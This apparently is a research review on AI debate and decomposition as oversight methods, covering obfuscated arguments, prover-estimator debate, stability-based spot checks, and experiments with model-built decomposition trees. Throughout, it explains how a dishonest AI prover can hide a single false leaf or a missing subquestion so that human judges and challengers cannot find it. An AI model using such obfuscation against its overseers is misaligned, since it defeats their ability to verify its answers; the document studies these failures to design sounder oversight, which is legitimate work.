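If G is true, both are true. If G is false, exactly one of them is false: the first if B is true, the second if B is false. Every true claim therefore splits into two true claims, and the one false claim splits into a true one and a false one. With B used to defend A and a further statement C used to defend A ⇒ F, the second level looks like this:

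| A | B | C | The only false leaf |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| false | true | either | B ⇒ A |
| false | false | either | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |
| true | either | true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| true | either | false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |

Each new level doubles the number of leaves, but only one leaf is ever false. At depth 10 there are 1,024 leaves, so a challenger with no further information has a 1 in 1,024 chance of picking the false one.

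A computer that could evaluate the leaves would quickly check all 1,024, but the liar can easily make the tree deeper. Because a debate follows only one path, each extra level requires just one more split from the liar but doubles the number of leaves the challenger has to search. A tree of depth 40 has about a trillion leaves.

In every split of these trees, the two claims together entail the claim above them, so the correct answer to every sufficiency question is yes. Below the top split, each pair of claims is also equivalent to the claim it supports, which satisfies the strict definition of completeness. An engineer could inspect all 1,023 splits of the depth-10 tree, correctly find no omission, and still accept a false conclusion. If every split is complete and the top answer is false, some leaf below it must be false, but the completeness of the splits doesn't help anyone find that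 leaf.

The same trick can hide an omission. Suppose the database tree has a sufficiency question at each of its 156 splits, and exactly one of the answers is false. A challenger that knows only that the tree overlooks something can still give any particular split about a 99.4% chance of being complete.

### Why the judge can't take the challenger's word for it

The honest challenger in the logic example can say only that one of the 1,024 leaves is false and that any given leaf is 99.9% likely to be true. Barnes and Christiano added a rule that lets debaters state probabilities that depend on earlier answers. The challenger can then say that two claims are each 50% likely to be true, but that if the first is true, the second is false. This lets the challenger express what it knows, but it still can't show the judge a specific flaw.

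A dishonest challenger can also claim that a long, correct argument contains a flaw they can't locate. If the judge believes such claims, true conclusions that need long arguments will lose, and if not, obfuscated arguments will win. Checking a few leaves hardly helps, because all of the honest argument's leaves are true and so are almost all of the obfuscated one's.

### Iterated amplification

Iterated amplification has no opposing debater, but it has a similar problem. In a comment below Barnes and Christiano's post, Barnes describes the counterpart of an obfuscated argument as a decomposition that includes questions the model doesn't know how to answer. Such a decomposition gives a wrong answer, but one may have to unpack the whole tree of questions to tell it from a good decomposition that gives a right answer.

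A person might ask a model, for each of a million intervals, whether it contains a factor of RSA-2048. A model that can't factor the number would do well to answer no every time, since at least 999,998 of those answers are right. The person combines the answers and wrongly concludes that the number is prime. An unlucky choice of subquestions is enough to cause this error, even if nobody is dishonest.

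On a sample of intervals, the model would appear almost perfectly accurate. Training on correct answers wouldn't help much either, because the model would be penalised very little for continuing to answer "no". An answer of "I don't know" would be better, and the person would then have to look for another decomposition, such as one based on the fast test for primes. But this requires a model that can identify questions it can't answer, and a person who doesn't accept "no" just because it is nearly always right.

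### Possible ways out

Obfuscated arguments can be hard for a judge to recognise by their form. They are long and need every step to be right, and they tend to differ from the reasoning that led the debater to its answer, but Barnes and Christiano found that honest arguments can have both features. An expert who relied on intuition has to replace it with explicit steps that a layperson can check, so the argument may look unlike the expert's own thinking. Barnes told Filan that in mechanics she might be suspicious of an argument about forces where one about energy would be simpler, but that in quantum physics she would have no idea which arguments were reasonable.

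One commenter on *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that obfuscation may only be possible in particular circumstances, because the debater has to spread the chance of error over many leaves, which is easy for prime factors but may often be difficult. A reply argues that weak forms of obfuscation are common, for instance when someone claims to have found the best option and further work would turn up a better one. But in most such cases a challenger who is allowed more effort can win. Factoring is unusual because partial progress reveals almost nothing.

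Another possibility is to hold a separate debate about whether the argument is searchable, meaning that the opponent should be able to find any flaw it has. The honest debater could probably win that debate in the prime-factor example. But Barnes and Christiano expect the reasons for such a judgment to be hard to defend in general. For example, a physicist may distrust an approach because it has made many earlier problems messy, but be unable to turn that experience into steps a judge can check.

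*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes testing searchability with a planted problem. In the factoring case, the challenger multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the opponent about the factors of the product. If the copy denies that there is a factor in an interval where the challenger knows there is one, the challenger has caught it in a lie. This works only if the copy can't tell the planted problem from a real one, and if the challenger can make a problem whose solution it knows. For some puzzles based on cryptographic hash functions, making even one solved example is as hard as solving the puzzle. If the copy answers "I don't know", that counts against the original claim only if the planted problem and the real one are about equally hard, and the paper leaves open how to make that condition precise.

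The debaters could also write out their whole arguments in language the judge understands, then quote contradictions or unsupported statements from each other's text. Barnes called this a good suggestion, close to how she imagined running debate in practice. But like doubly-efficient debate, it works only if the argument is short enough to write down. Barnes and Christiano also note that if the debaters can feasibly examine every step, a model trained to imitate a human checker could go through the whole proof without any debate.

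### What limited debaters can establish

Researchers originally had much larger hopes for debate. Irving and colleagues had shown that ideal debaters can settle every question in PSPACE. Barnes and Christiano used cross-examination to extend this result to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose answers depend on exponentially long arguments. For a 100-bit input, such an argument could take 2^100 steps, far more than any computer could write down. Real debaters have limited computing power, but the researchers hoped they would learn shortcuts in training that let them find their way through such arguments anyway.

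They later concluded that debate between limited debaters can establish only what lies in a smaller class, MA, named for Merlin and Arthur. Merlin, who is clever but untrustworthy, writes down a complete proof. Arthur has limited time and may toss coins to choose what to check, but he must reach the right verdict with high probability. The proof must be short enough for Arthur to read, which rules out exponentially long arguments.

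For debate, this means that if the debaters can examine about a million steps, we can trust only conclusions whose arguments are roughly that size. In the logic example, the challenger can search a tree of depth 20, which has about a million leaves, but not one of depth 40. The comparison with MA is an analogy, since real models have no sharp limit on what they can do, but the size of the tree matters in the same way.

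The database tree is well within that limit. Its 781 answers are few enough for a model to examine one by one, so obfuscation is a threat only if the model can't judge some of those answers. A company could require agents to keep their trees small enough for its challenger to search completely.

But much of what experts know doesn't fit into such trees. Barnes and Christiano think experts are justified in being 90% confident far more often than they can support that confidence with a written argument that a layperson could check. A model that relies on a rule of thumb from its training would have the same difficulty. Barnes explained to Filan that the model could claim the rule had worked well on each half of its training data and let the opponent dispute either half. But neither debater is likely to remember how well the rule worked on particular examples.

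Barnes and Christiano allow for arguments too large to search, provided that they stay correct unless many of their steps are wrong. A challenger can then find a flaw in a false argument by guessing. Brown-Cohen et al. and Li et al. have designed debate protocols around this kind of robustness.

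## Decompositions that survive a few wrong answers

A few checks reveal little about the database tree because one wrong answer among its 625 leaves can make the top answer false. Many questions can tolerate some wrong answers. Suppose an agent reports that most published studies of a drug show that it works. It lists 99 studies and says that 66 of them are sound and favour the drug. A majority is 50, so the report is wrong only if at least 17 of the 66 fail to hold up. If it is wrong, a study picked at random from the 66 has at least a 17 in 66 chance, or about one in four, of being bad. Checking eleven such picks then finds at least one bad study with a probability of more than 95%.

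This works without anyone knowing where the mistakes are. Changing the result would take 17 bad studies among the 66, and an agent can't hide that many the way it could hide one false step in a long argument. If it had claimed only 50 favourable studies, a single bad one could have changed the result, and a reviewer would have had to read nearly all of them. So a few checks can cover a large tree only if no small set of wrong answers can overturn the result.

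### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a debate protocol around this condition to stop dishonest debaters from winning with obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither side can locate. In their protocol, a *prover* defends an answer, while an *estimator* only has to say how likely each claim is to be true.

1. The prover answers the top question, and the estimator gives a probability that the correct answer is yes.
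2. The prover splits the question, and the estimator gives probabilities for the possible combinations of answers to the subquestions.
3. The prover chooses a subquestion for which it thinks the estimate is wrong, and says whether the estimate is too high or too low.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 with that subquestion until they reach a leaf, which the judge answers.

The prover scores points by correctly identifying whether an estimate is too high or too low. At a leaf, the score depends on the gap between the estimate and the judge's answer. Higher up, it depends on the gap between the estimate for a claim and the probability implied by the estimates for its subclaims. For example, if the estimator gave a claim a 30% chance but its probabilities for the subclaims imply 80%, the prover gains in proportion to the difference if it answered "too low" and loses the same amount if it answered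 "too high".

This means an estimator doesn't have to find the flaw in an obfuscated argument, such as the one false leaf in the logic tree with 1,024 leaves. It can give each leaf a 1,023 in 1,024 chance of being true. If the prover picks a leaf and says "too low", it gains 1/1,024 of a point when the leaf is true and loses 1,023/1,024 when it is false. The prover knows no more than the estimator about where the flaw is, so its gains and losses cancel on average.

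An honest prover must also be able to win, and this is harder. Suppose a true claim depends on five true subclaims. A dishonest estimator could say that exactly one of the five is false, and that each is equally likely to be the false one. It would then give each subclaim an 80% chance of being true and the claim itself a 0% chance. These estimates are consistent, so the prover can only object that each 80% should be 100%. The estimator has split an error of 100 percentage points into five errors of 20, and it can do the same again one level down.

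*Stability* limits how far an error can shrink in this way. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, sub-answers that are each wrong with probability at most ε give a combined answer that is wrong with probability at most ρε, even if the errors are correlated. With five subclaims that must all hold, ρ is 5. For the drug, ρ is only about 4 despite the 99 subclaims, because an estimator can deny the majority only by giving each of the 66 favourable studies about a one in four chance of being bad.

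To offset the shrinking, the protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ at every level. With ρ = 4 and three levels, the consistency checks count for 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4 of a point per unit of error, and the judge's verdict counts for a full point. Whatever the estimator gains by shrinking its error at one level, it then loses at the next. If its opening estimate is off by e and it shrinks the error as fast as stability allows, its net loss over d levels is

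(ρ^−d − ρ^−(d+1)) × e,

or 3e/256 in this example. Against an honest prover, then, the estimator does best by being honest too.

The prover also gets a small reward at the start if its answer matches a random draw from the estimator's opening probability. An honest prover with a stable decomposition therefore scores at least ρ^−(d+1) points on average against any estimator, or 1/256 here. For any dishonest prover, some estimator limits the prover's average score to about 1/256 times the share of questions it answers correctly. A prover that maximises its score therefore has to answer nearly all questions correctly. Only the honest prover's minimum score depends on stability. Without it, a true answer may lose, but the limit on a dishonest prover's score still holds.

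The theorem guarantees correct answers only on average over many questions, and the estimator has to adapt to the particular prover it faces. To keep the error rate below 5% in the example with ρ = 4 and three levels, the prover must have a stable decomposition that it can answer completely for all but about one question in 25,600. The bound on the estimator's size contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subquestions. That is about 33,000 for five subquestions but more than 10^89 for 99 studies, so the guarantee is practical only for splits into a few subquestions. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists, constructing it with a procedure that requires the true answers at every step. Nobody can carry out that procedure for a hard question, so training would have to find such an estimator some other way.

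An earlier preprint defined stability using conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the mistake, and the July 2026 revision instead limits the probability of error for each sub-answer on its own.

### The dispute over obfuscated arguments

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the protocol in a forum post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Beth Barnes, who had led the physics experiments, wrote the main critical comment. She was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She also found the paper's title, which promises to avoid obfuscation, a bit misleading.

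Barnes had described the problem as telling honest arguments apart from dishonest ones when both are long and delicate. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated was always enough to avoid being fooled. The new protocol does something similar, since a true claim with a delicate argument loses along with the false ones. In her view, it doesn't solve the examples she and Christiano started from. Another participant suggested that the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem, because they hadn't realised that only honest arguments were at risk.

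The two points are compatible, and the logic tree shows why Barnes's matters. Each split has two claims that must both hold, so ρ is 2. At depth 10, the tree has ρ^d = 1,024 leaves. An honest prover with a tree of this shape would have an expected reward of only 1/2,048, and at depth 40 the reward would be too small to detect. As another commenter noted, any argument in which errors can accumulate has this problem, including a proof in which every step must be right.

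Brown-Cohen and Irving had raised the limitation themselves. They argued that stable versions of an argument exist whenever enough independent pieces of evidence support its basic claims, but they left open how often such evidence exists. They wrote this before the definition of stability was corrected. Their reasoning also requires someone to judge whether the pieces of evidence are independent, which they aren't if, for example, they come from three studies that reuse the same patients.

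### Fractional block sensitivity

Once a split is stable, the estimator's probabilities are unnecessary, and Li and colleagues replace them with a random draw. Their protocol relies on stability being the same as *fractional block sensitivity*, a quantity from the theory of how many questions an algorithm must ask to compute a function.

The definition starts from a combination rule and a list of answers to the subquestions. A *sensitive block* is a set of these answers such that reversing all of them at once changes the combined answer. To find the fractional block sensitivity ρ, give every sensitive block B a weight w_B of zero or more, and make the total weight as large as possible. The only restriction is that the blocks containing any one answer may weigh at most 1 together:

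ρ = max Σ_B w_B, subject to Σ_{B containing i} w_B ≤ 1 for every answer i.

This is a linear program, and like every linear program it has a *dual*, a second problem with the same optimum. In the dual, the answers themselves have weights t_i of zero or more. The total should be as small as possible, but every sensitive block must weigh at least 1:

ρ = min Σ_i t_i, subject to Σ_{i in B} t_i ≥ 1 for every sensitive block B.

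With three answers, all yes, and a majority rule, the sensitive blocks are the three pairs and the set of all three answers. If each pair has weight 1/2, every answer carries a weight of exactly 1, because it is in two pairs, and the total is 1.5. In the dual, a weight of 1/2 on each answer gives every pair a weight of 1, and the total is also 1.5. Because the totals are equal, neither can be improved, and ρ is 1.5.

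If all the answers must be yes, each answer is a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is the number of subquestions. For the drug, every sensitive block contains at least 17 of the 66 favourable studies. It is therefore enough to give each favourable study a weight of 1/17 and the other 33 studies a weight of 0, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. Li and colleagues use the round value of 4, which holds for any large number of studies when two thirds are favourable.

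A checker can also use the weights in the dual to decide which answers to check. An answer with weight 0 needs no check, and an answer that could overturn the result by itself always has a weight of at least 1.

### The protocol of Li and colleagues

Before the debate, everyone agrees on the combination rule and on an upper limit for ρ. The prover answers the top question, and then the following happens at every level:

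1. The prover splits the current question and answers all the subquestions. If these answers don't produce its earlier answer under the combination rule, it loses.
2. The challenger solves the dual program. If ρ is above the limit, the prover loses.
3. Otherwise, the challenger draws one subquestion at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights t_i, and the debate continues with that subquestion.

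At the leaf, the judge gives the correct answer, and the prover wins if it gave the same one.

If the prover's top answer is wrong, the prover loses with probability at least ρ^−d, where ρ is the agreed limit and d is the depth. The proof follows the wrong answer down the tree. Suppose the prover's answer to the current question is wrong but passes the checks in steps 1 and 2. Let B be the set of its wrong sub-answers.

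- B can't be empty. If every sub-answer were correct, the combined answer would be correct too, because the split is complete.
- B is a sensitive block. Reversing the answers in B makes all the sub-answers correct, and this changes the combined answer from wrong to right.
- The answers in B therefore have a total weight of at least 1, while all the answers together weigh at most ρ. The challenger draws a wrong answer with a probability of at least 1/ρ.

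The debate then continues from another wrong answer, so the same reasoning applies. After d levels, it has reached a wrong leaf with probability at least (1/ρ)^d, unless the prover has already lost by failing a check.

A single run often misses a false claim, so the challenger repeats the debate. With ρ = 4 and three levels, a false claim survives one run with a probability of at most 63/64. After 191 runs, its chance of surviving them all is below 5%. At five minutes per leaf and one leaf per run, the judge needs about 16 hours. Judging all 99³ = 970,299 leaves in the tree would take more than nine years of round-the-clock work.

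The saving depends heavily on how clear the majority is. The following figures assume 99 subclaims per split, three levels, and the same proportions throughout:

| Rule | Subclaims said to be true | How many must be false to change the result | ρ, rounded up | Runs for a 95% chance of catching a false claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| majority | 99 | 50 | 2 | 23 |
| majority | 74 | 25 | 3 | 80 |
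| majority | 66 | 17 | 4 | 191 |
| majority | 60 | 11 | 6 | 646 |
| majority | 50 | 1 | 50 | about 374,000 |
| all must hold | 99 | 1 | 99 | about 2.9 million |

In the last row, using random branches takes three times as many checks as reading every leaf once. The database tree is of this type. Its splits have ρ = 5, and 5^4 = 625, which is its number of leaves, so the method saves no checks.

A limit of 4 also means that a prover with 50 favourable studies out of 99 loses at once, even if all 50 are sound. A higher limit would let it argue its case, but catching each false claim would then take more runs. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, since one should distrust an argument that relies on fuzzy judgements and fails if a single one is wrong.

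The guarantee is stronger than that of prover-estimator debate because it holds for each question instead of on average, and an honest challenger doesn't need to adapt to its opponent. The challenger also doesn't need to know anything about drugs, because it only looks at how the subclaims combine, so it can be a copy of the prover with the same blind spots. An ordinary computer program could act as the challenger whenever the dual program is easy to solve, as it is for majority rule. But an arbitrary rule for combining 99 answers could have an astronomical number of sensitive blocks.

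The judge, however, must never make a mistake. If it wrongly rejects 1% of correct leaves, an honest prover has about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. Counting losses instead of stopping at the first one would help. If the judge also wrongly accepts 1% of false leaves, an honest prover loses 1% of its runs and a dishonest one loses at least 2.5%, but it takes roughly 750 runs to tell these rates apart reliably.

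### Adding the sufficiency question

The first step of the proof uses completeness to show that at least one sub-answer must be wrong. In the database tree no sub-answer is wrong, so the prover wins however often the engineer repeats the debate. Li and colleagues assume that people can verify that every accepted split is complete, and the theorem protects against omissions only if that assumption holds.

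If people can't verify that a split is complete, the prover can add a sufficiency question to every split: whether the listed subquestions are enough to settle the question above. The new rule gives yes only if the old rule does and the listed subquestions are enough. A prover with an incomplete split therefore loses even if the claim is true, so unsupported claims count as rejected.

The sufficiency question raises ρ by exactly 1. Li and colleagues don't calculate this increase, but it follows from the dual program. A no to the sufficiency question changes the result by itself, so that question is a sensitive block of its own and needs a weight of 1, which also covers every larger block that contains it. The remaining blocks are the same as before, and the old weights, which add up to the original ρ, still cover them.

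For the drug, ρ rises from 4 to 5, and the number of runs over three levels rises from 191 to 373. The extra runs are worth it because they protect against omissions anywhere in the tree. If the omission is in the top split and the judge can recognise it directly, only 14 runs are needed for a 95% chance of reaching the sufficiency question, since the challenger draws it in one run out of five.

These figures assume that the judge can answer the sufficiency question directly or that the question has its own robust decomposition, with ρ no higher than 5 at each level. This assumption is the weak point, because a claim that nothing is missing usually rests on a list of conditions that must all be true, such as that the search covered every medical database and that nobody withheld unfavourable results. With 20 such conditions, ρ is 20 at that split even if the rest of the tree is robust.

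It can help to reword the claim so that the prover only has to show that studies missing from its list of 99 wouldn't change the majority, not that the list is complete. If 66 of the listed studies are favourable, it would take at least 33 missing unfavourable ones to remove the majority. It is much easier to be sure that a search didn't miss 33 unfavourable studies than that it missed none. But this margin only covers missing studies, not other kinds of missing subquestions. If all 99 studies used the same faulty blood test, the missing subquestion is about the test, and one honest answer to it could outweigh the whole count.

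The migration has no such margin. Adding the sufficiency question raises ρ from 5 to 6 at each split, and 6^4 is 1,296, which is more than the 781 judgements a full audit needs. The engineer would do better to check everything, or to find a challenger that knows about scheduled jobs.

### Why random branches can't do better

Li and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Suppose that every split in a tree has a fractional block sensitivity of at least ρ and that all the leaves are different questions. Any method that reaches the right verdict with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whether the top answer is true or false, must then put at least

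(1 − 2ε) × ρ^d

questions to the judge. With ρ = 4, three levels and an error rate of 5%, that is 58 questions. The 191 runs are therefore within a small factor of the best possible. The bound holds even if the checker can see the whole tree and has an honest challenger to help.

However the checker spreads m questions over the leaves of such a tree, some sensitive block of leaves receives, on average, at most 1/ρ^d of them. If the answers in that block are false, the top answer changes. But the checker asks about a leaf in the block with probability at most m/ρ^d, and otherwise it gets the same answers as if every leaf were correct.

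This argument treats human judgement as a black box, so the checker and its challenger can learn what a person would say about a leaf only by asking, and the challenger's questions count towards the total. Real models can often predict the answers. A challenger that can recognise a badly designed trial by reading it can go straight to that trial, and the judge then needs to give only one verdict. The lower bound therefore applies to challengers that have no information about the leaves, which is the situation an obfuscated argument creates.

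Li and colleagues conclude that better protocols will need to do more than treat human judgement as a black box. In other areas of complexity theory, the most powerful proof methods examine the program that computes the answers. Li and colleagues find it implausible that anyone could examine human judgement this way, because it would require something like reading its code, but they leave open whether a milder assumption would help.

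### Spot checks with a single prover

A second AI system may not be necessary if the challenger only makes random draws. Chen and colleagues show how one untrusted prover can convince a verifier about a robust computation.

They first had to get around an impossibility result. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved that no succinct argument system can handle all computations that use a random oracle. A succinct argument is a proof that takes far less work to check than the computation itself, and that no cheat with limited computing power can fake. A random oracle is a black box that gives a random but fixed answer to each question. The obstacle is a computation whose result depends on every one of the oracle's answers, such as a tree in which every leaf must be true.

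Their way out is to restrict the computation. They call it ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a share ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their simplest protocol, with human judgement in the role of the oracle, works like this:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation and lists every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of the list. This lets it reveal any entry later, but not change one.
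3. Using an established cryptographic method, it proves that the computation, given the answers on the list, asks exactly those questions and produces the claimed output.
4. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, and the prover reveals them. The verifier asks a person each of these questions and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

If more than a share ε of the answers are wrong, a random sample of 2/ε answers misses all the wrong ones with a probability of at most about 14%. If fewer are wrong, robustness guarantees that the output is still right. For ε = 1%, the verifier has to check 200 answers, or 299 to catch a cheat 95% of the time. Random sampling gave little assurance about the database tree, but it works for a robust computation because the verifier only needs to know that at most 1% of the answers are wrong.

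The random sample needs more draws to find an error than Li and colleagues' protocol does. In the three-level drug example, a false top answer requires at least 17³ = 4,913 wrong leaves, or about 0.5% of the total, so it takes about 590 random leaves to find one with 95% probability. Weighted draws need 191 because they skip the studies that the prover has conceded. The single prover also has to work out all 970,299 answers before the first check, and both sides need an exact description of the computation from the start. In Li and colleagues' protocol, the tree can grow during the debate.

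Robustness is harder when later questions depend on earlier answers. If someone wrongly answers that no jobs ran during the copy, the follow-up questions about those jobs are never asked. Chen and colleagues' definition accounts for this by recalculating the later questions after each wrong answer and requiring that the output still be correct.

They also show that if the black box is a low-degree polynomial, the verifier needs to query it only once, even when the computation isn't robust. Two different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so checking one random point almost certainly exposes a prover that lies about any answer. The lower bound of Li and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because a polynomial has much more structure than an arbitrary black box. A database can be converted into such a polynomial, but nobody knows how to do this for human judgement.

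None of these methods can find a missing subquestion, because they require the verifier to already have a description of the right computation. Chen and colleagues list as an open problem the case where the verifier has no such description, since it covers tasks that people don't know how to do themselves.

### Which tasks are robust

Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect ρ to be low when a question is decided by many uncertain pieces of evidence, as in empirical science and legal arguments. They put mathematical proofs at the other extreme and suggest using a proof checker such as Lean to verify the mathematical parts of a task and debate to handle the rest. Nobody has measured how many real tasks have a low ρ, and Chen and colleagues call for experiments to find out.

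Even their own opening example doesn't seem to qualify. In it, a model drafts a long legal contract and somebody must verify that every passage is correct. One bad clause in 300 makes that claim false, so the task is as fragile as the database tree. Robustness depends as much on the facts of a case as on its type. A question about a drug is robust when two thirds of the studies are favourable, but the same question is fragile when the count is 50 to 49.

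One remedy is to make a weaker claim. "No record is missing" is fragile, but "at least 99% of the records arrived" is easy to check with 299 records drawn at random from the old database as it stands the next morning. That might satisfy a company moving an archive of web traffic, but it is no use for invoices, because a single night's billing could easily be less than 1% of the records.

However, changing the combination rule is not a safe way to make a tree robust. Accepting the migration when four of the five answers are yes would let the top split tolerate one error, but it would also approve a migration that had lost a whole table. The rule has to match how the answers bear on the question, and only some questions have a rule that both does this and tolerates errors.

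Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for example by rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This reduces accidental errors. If people independently misjudge 5% of questions, the chance of at least one wrong answer among five is about 23%. With a majority vote of three people on each question, that chance falls below 4%.

Redundancy of this type doesn't lower ρ, though. If nine people answer each of the five database questions, five wrong answers to the same question are enough to change the result. That is 5 of 45 answers, or one in nine, compared with one in five when one person answered each question. Repeating the questions therefore raises ρ from 5 to 9, which makes the tree more fragile by the measure that determines how many spot checks the engineer needs. It does improve the chance that the majority answer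 to every question is right to begin with.

Separate arguments for the whole conclusion are more useful than repeated questions within one argument. For the migration, one argument could rest on a direct comparison of the two databases, another on the log of writes, and a third on a check of the totals against the billing department's own accounts. If at least two of the three must support the conclusion, the top split has a ρ of 1.5 when all three do. However many arguments the company adds, ρ stays below 2 as long as they all support the conclusion.

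Such a vote helps only if the arguments can fail independently. If all three start from the snapshot, they will all be wrong in the same way. The comparison with the billing department's accounts helps because the people who keep those accounts know about the two o'clock job even if the agent doesn't.

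## What experiments with decomposition and debate have found

Researchers have built decomposition trees and challengers with language models and measured how often the final answers were right. These experiments are much more informative about wrong answers than about missing subquestions, because in most of them the task determines the right subquestions.

### Splits that follow from the task

In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) at OpenAI tried decomposition on whole novels, when the company's language models could read only a few pages at once. A simple program cut each book into chunks. A model summarised each chunk, then summarised about a dozen of these summaries together, and repeated this until there was one summary of the whole book. People trained the model by writing summaries and by choosing the better of two that it had written.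 They could do this without reading the book, because each task involved only a short text. Collecting such data without decomposition would have cost over 50 times as much per example.

The split is complete because the chunks contain every page of the book. Yet the final summaries often lacked important details, and they matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5% of books. The model's best-rated summary of *A Promised Land*, Barack Obama's memoir, begins with his election as president. The best-rated human summary also covers his childhood, his marriage and his time in the Senate. The model had processed the pages on all of this, but a summary at some stage left it out.

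The fixed split guarantees that the model covers every page, but it is hard to prevent such losses one step at a time. When the model summarises chapter 2, it has summaries of earlier chapters but not later ones, so it can't know that a letter mentioned in passing will decide the plot in chapter 30. A person comparing two higher-level summaries sees only the lower-level summaries they were made from, which already omit the letter. Each step also earned its own reward in training, so the model wasn't penalised for dropping the letter when this made the final summary worse.

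In arithmetic, it is clear which steps are needed. EleutherAI, a research group, gave GPT-3 (the model family that Wu and colleagues also used) expressions such as (9 + (1 − 3) × 7) × 6. GPT-3 got 66% of the simplest expressions right when it worked from the inside out and wrote down each step, compared with 15% when it answered at once. With three levels of nesting, the figures fell to 17% and under 2%. The share of steps with a mistake rose from 34% to 80%, and almost half of the outputs were malformed, mostly because of unbalanced brackets. Outputs with too few steps also counted as malformed, which a program could check because the expression determines how many steps there should be.

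EleutherAI also tried word problems with five possible answers each. GPT-3 got about 21% to 22% of them right, which is hardly better than guessing, and examples with worked solutions didn't help. The dataset was messy, but EleutherAI also suspects that GPT-3 found it too hard to work out which calculations a problem needed. Decomposition therefore helped when brackets dictated the steps, but not when the model had to find them. This difference matters more than the scores themselves, because GPT-3 is far weaker than current models.

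Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025) measured how often a model's splits were right in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*. They used Llama 3 70B, an open model from 2024, and told it that "the decomposition must be complete". In one task, the model had to pick out a certain letter from every word in a list. It could split the list into shorter ones, solve those and merge the results. The examples in its instructions came from other tasks.

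| Words in the list | Splits correct | Leaves correct | Merges correct | Final answers correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| 20 | 100% | 92% | 96% | 71% |
| 50 | 100% | 92% | 93% | 42% |
| 90 | 100% | 90% | 81% | 11% |

All the errors came from leaves and merges, and none came from splits. That is encouraging only for tasks of this kind, where a split is complete if every word is in one of the shorter lists. An engineer could check that by counting the words, but counting wouldn't show whether a list of the ways a company could lose its records is complete.

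Despite the errors, decomposition did better than several attempts at solving the whole problem at once when the list was longer than a threshold somewhere between 10 and 20 words. Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues also prove that decomposition helps only if the chance of a correct split times the chance of a correct merge is greater than the chance of a correct direct answer. For example, a model that merges correctly 81% of the time can't gain from decomposing a problem that it solves directly 85% of the time.

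The proof assumes that a merge can't repair earlier mistakes, but in the experiments merges sometimes did. In another task, the model had to replace each word with its length and then reverse the list. It sometimes wrote a subproblem that said "Reverse the following list:" with no list after it. When merging, the model was given both the original problem and the subproblems, so it could detect that the list was missing and solve the problem from scratch. The omission in the database tree is harder to detect because each of the five questions makes sense as it stands.

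Meyerson and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, took this kind of decomposition to an extreme by having each call to a language model choose just one move. Their system, MAKER, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 2^20 − 1 = 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. The system repeated each call until one move was a fixed number of votes ahead, and it discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable, such as excessive length.

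The voting works remarkably well. Suppose that each vote is right 99% of the time, that votes are independent, and that all wrong votes are for the same move. Without voting, the chance of getting through even 1,000 moves is about 1 in 23,000. If a move needs a lead of k votes to win, the wrong one wins with probability

1 / (1 + 99^k).

For k = 4, this is about 1 in 96 million, and the chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves is about 99%.

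But voting can only correct wrong answers to subquestions, not find subquestions that are missing. The researchers gave the model a strategy that solves the puzzle, so the complete list of moves was already determined before the first call.

### Subquestions that the model chooses

When a model has to decide which subquestions to ask, it may leave out necessary ones. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic studied this kind of decomposition in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), using 1,200 multiple-choice questions, such as whether two bands had the same number of members. In their method called factored decomposition, a model writes a list of subquestions, and separate calls answer them without access to the original question. The model then revises the list and continues until it signals that it has enough information, a judgment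 that nobody checks.

Factored decomposition got 81.8% of the questions right, compared with 79.7% for answering directly after seeing some examples and 86.0% for reasoning step by step in one piece. Its advantage over step-by-step reasoning was that the final answer depended more on the reasoning the model had written down. Cutting off the end of the reasoning changed the answer more, scoring 20.5 on the researchers' measure of this effect, compared with 10.8 for step-by-step reasoning. Misleading hints in the question, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points, compared with 11.3 for step-by-step reasoning.

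This matters to an auditor because a model can base its answer on something that its list of subquestions doesn't mention. This happens less with factored decomposition, so checking the list comes closer to checking the real reasoning. But an omission can also do more harm, because a call that answers one subquestion can't use anything in the original question that the subquestion leaves out. This may explain some of the lost accuracy.

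Training can make the problem worse if it rewards only solved subtasks. In *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents*, Lyu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that such a reward doesn't depend on whether the subtasks were the right ones to create. They train a 4-billion-parameter model to delegate subtasks to copies of itself. Before a copy starts work, the model writes criteria for judging the result. It learns to write better criteria by comparing its scores with independently checked successes and failures.

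To reward good decomposition, Lyu and colleagues add a separate reward for each delegated subtask:

reward = R × (leaves below the subtask) / (leaves in the whole tree),

where R is the score for the whole task and is 0 if the task failed. In the database tree, each of the five top subquestions has 125 of the 625 leaves below it, so each would earn 0.2 × R. These shares add up to 1 whether or not a subquestion is missing, because the formula counts only leaves that the agent created. An omission therefore affects the reward only if it lowers R. If the engineer had accepted the migration report, R would have been 1.

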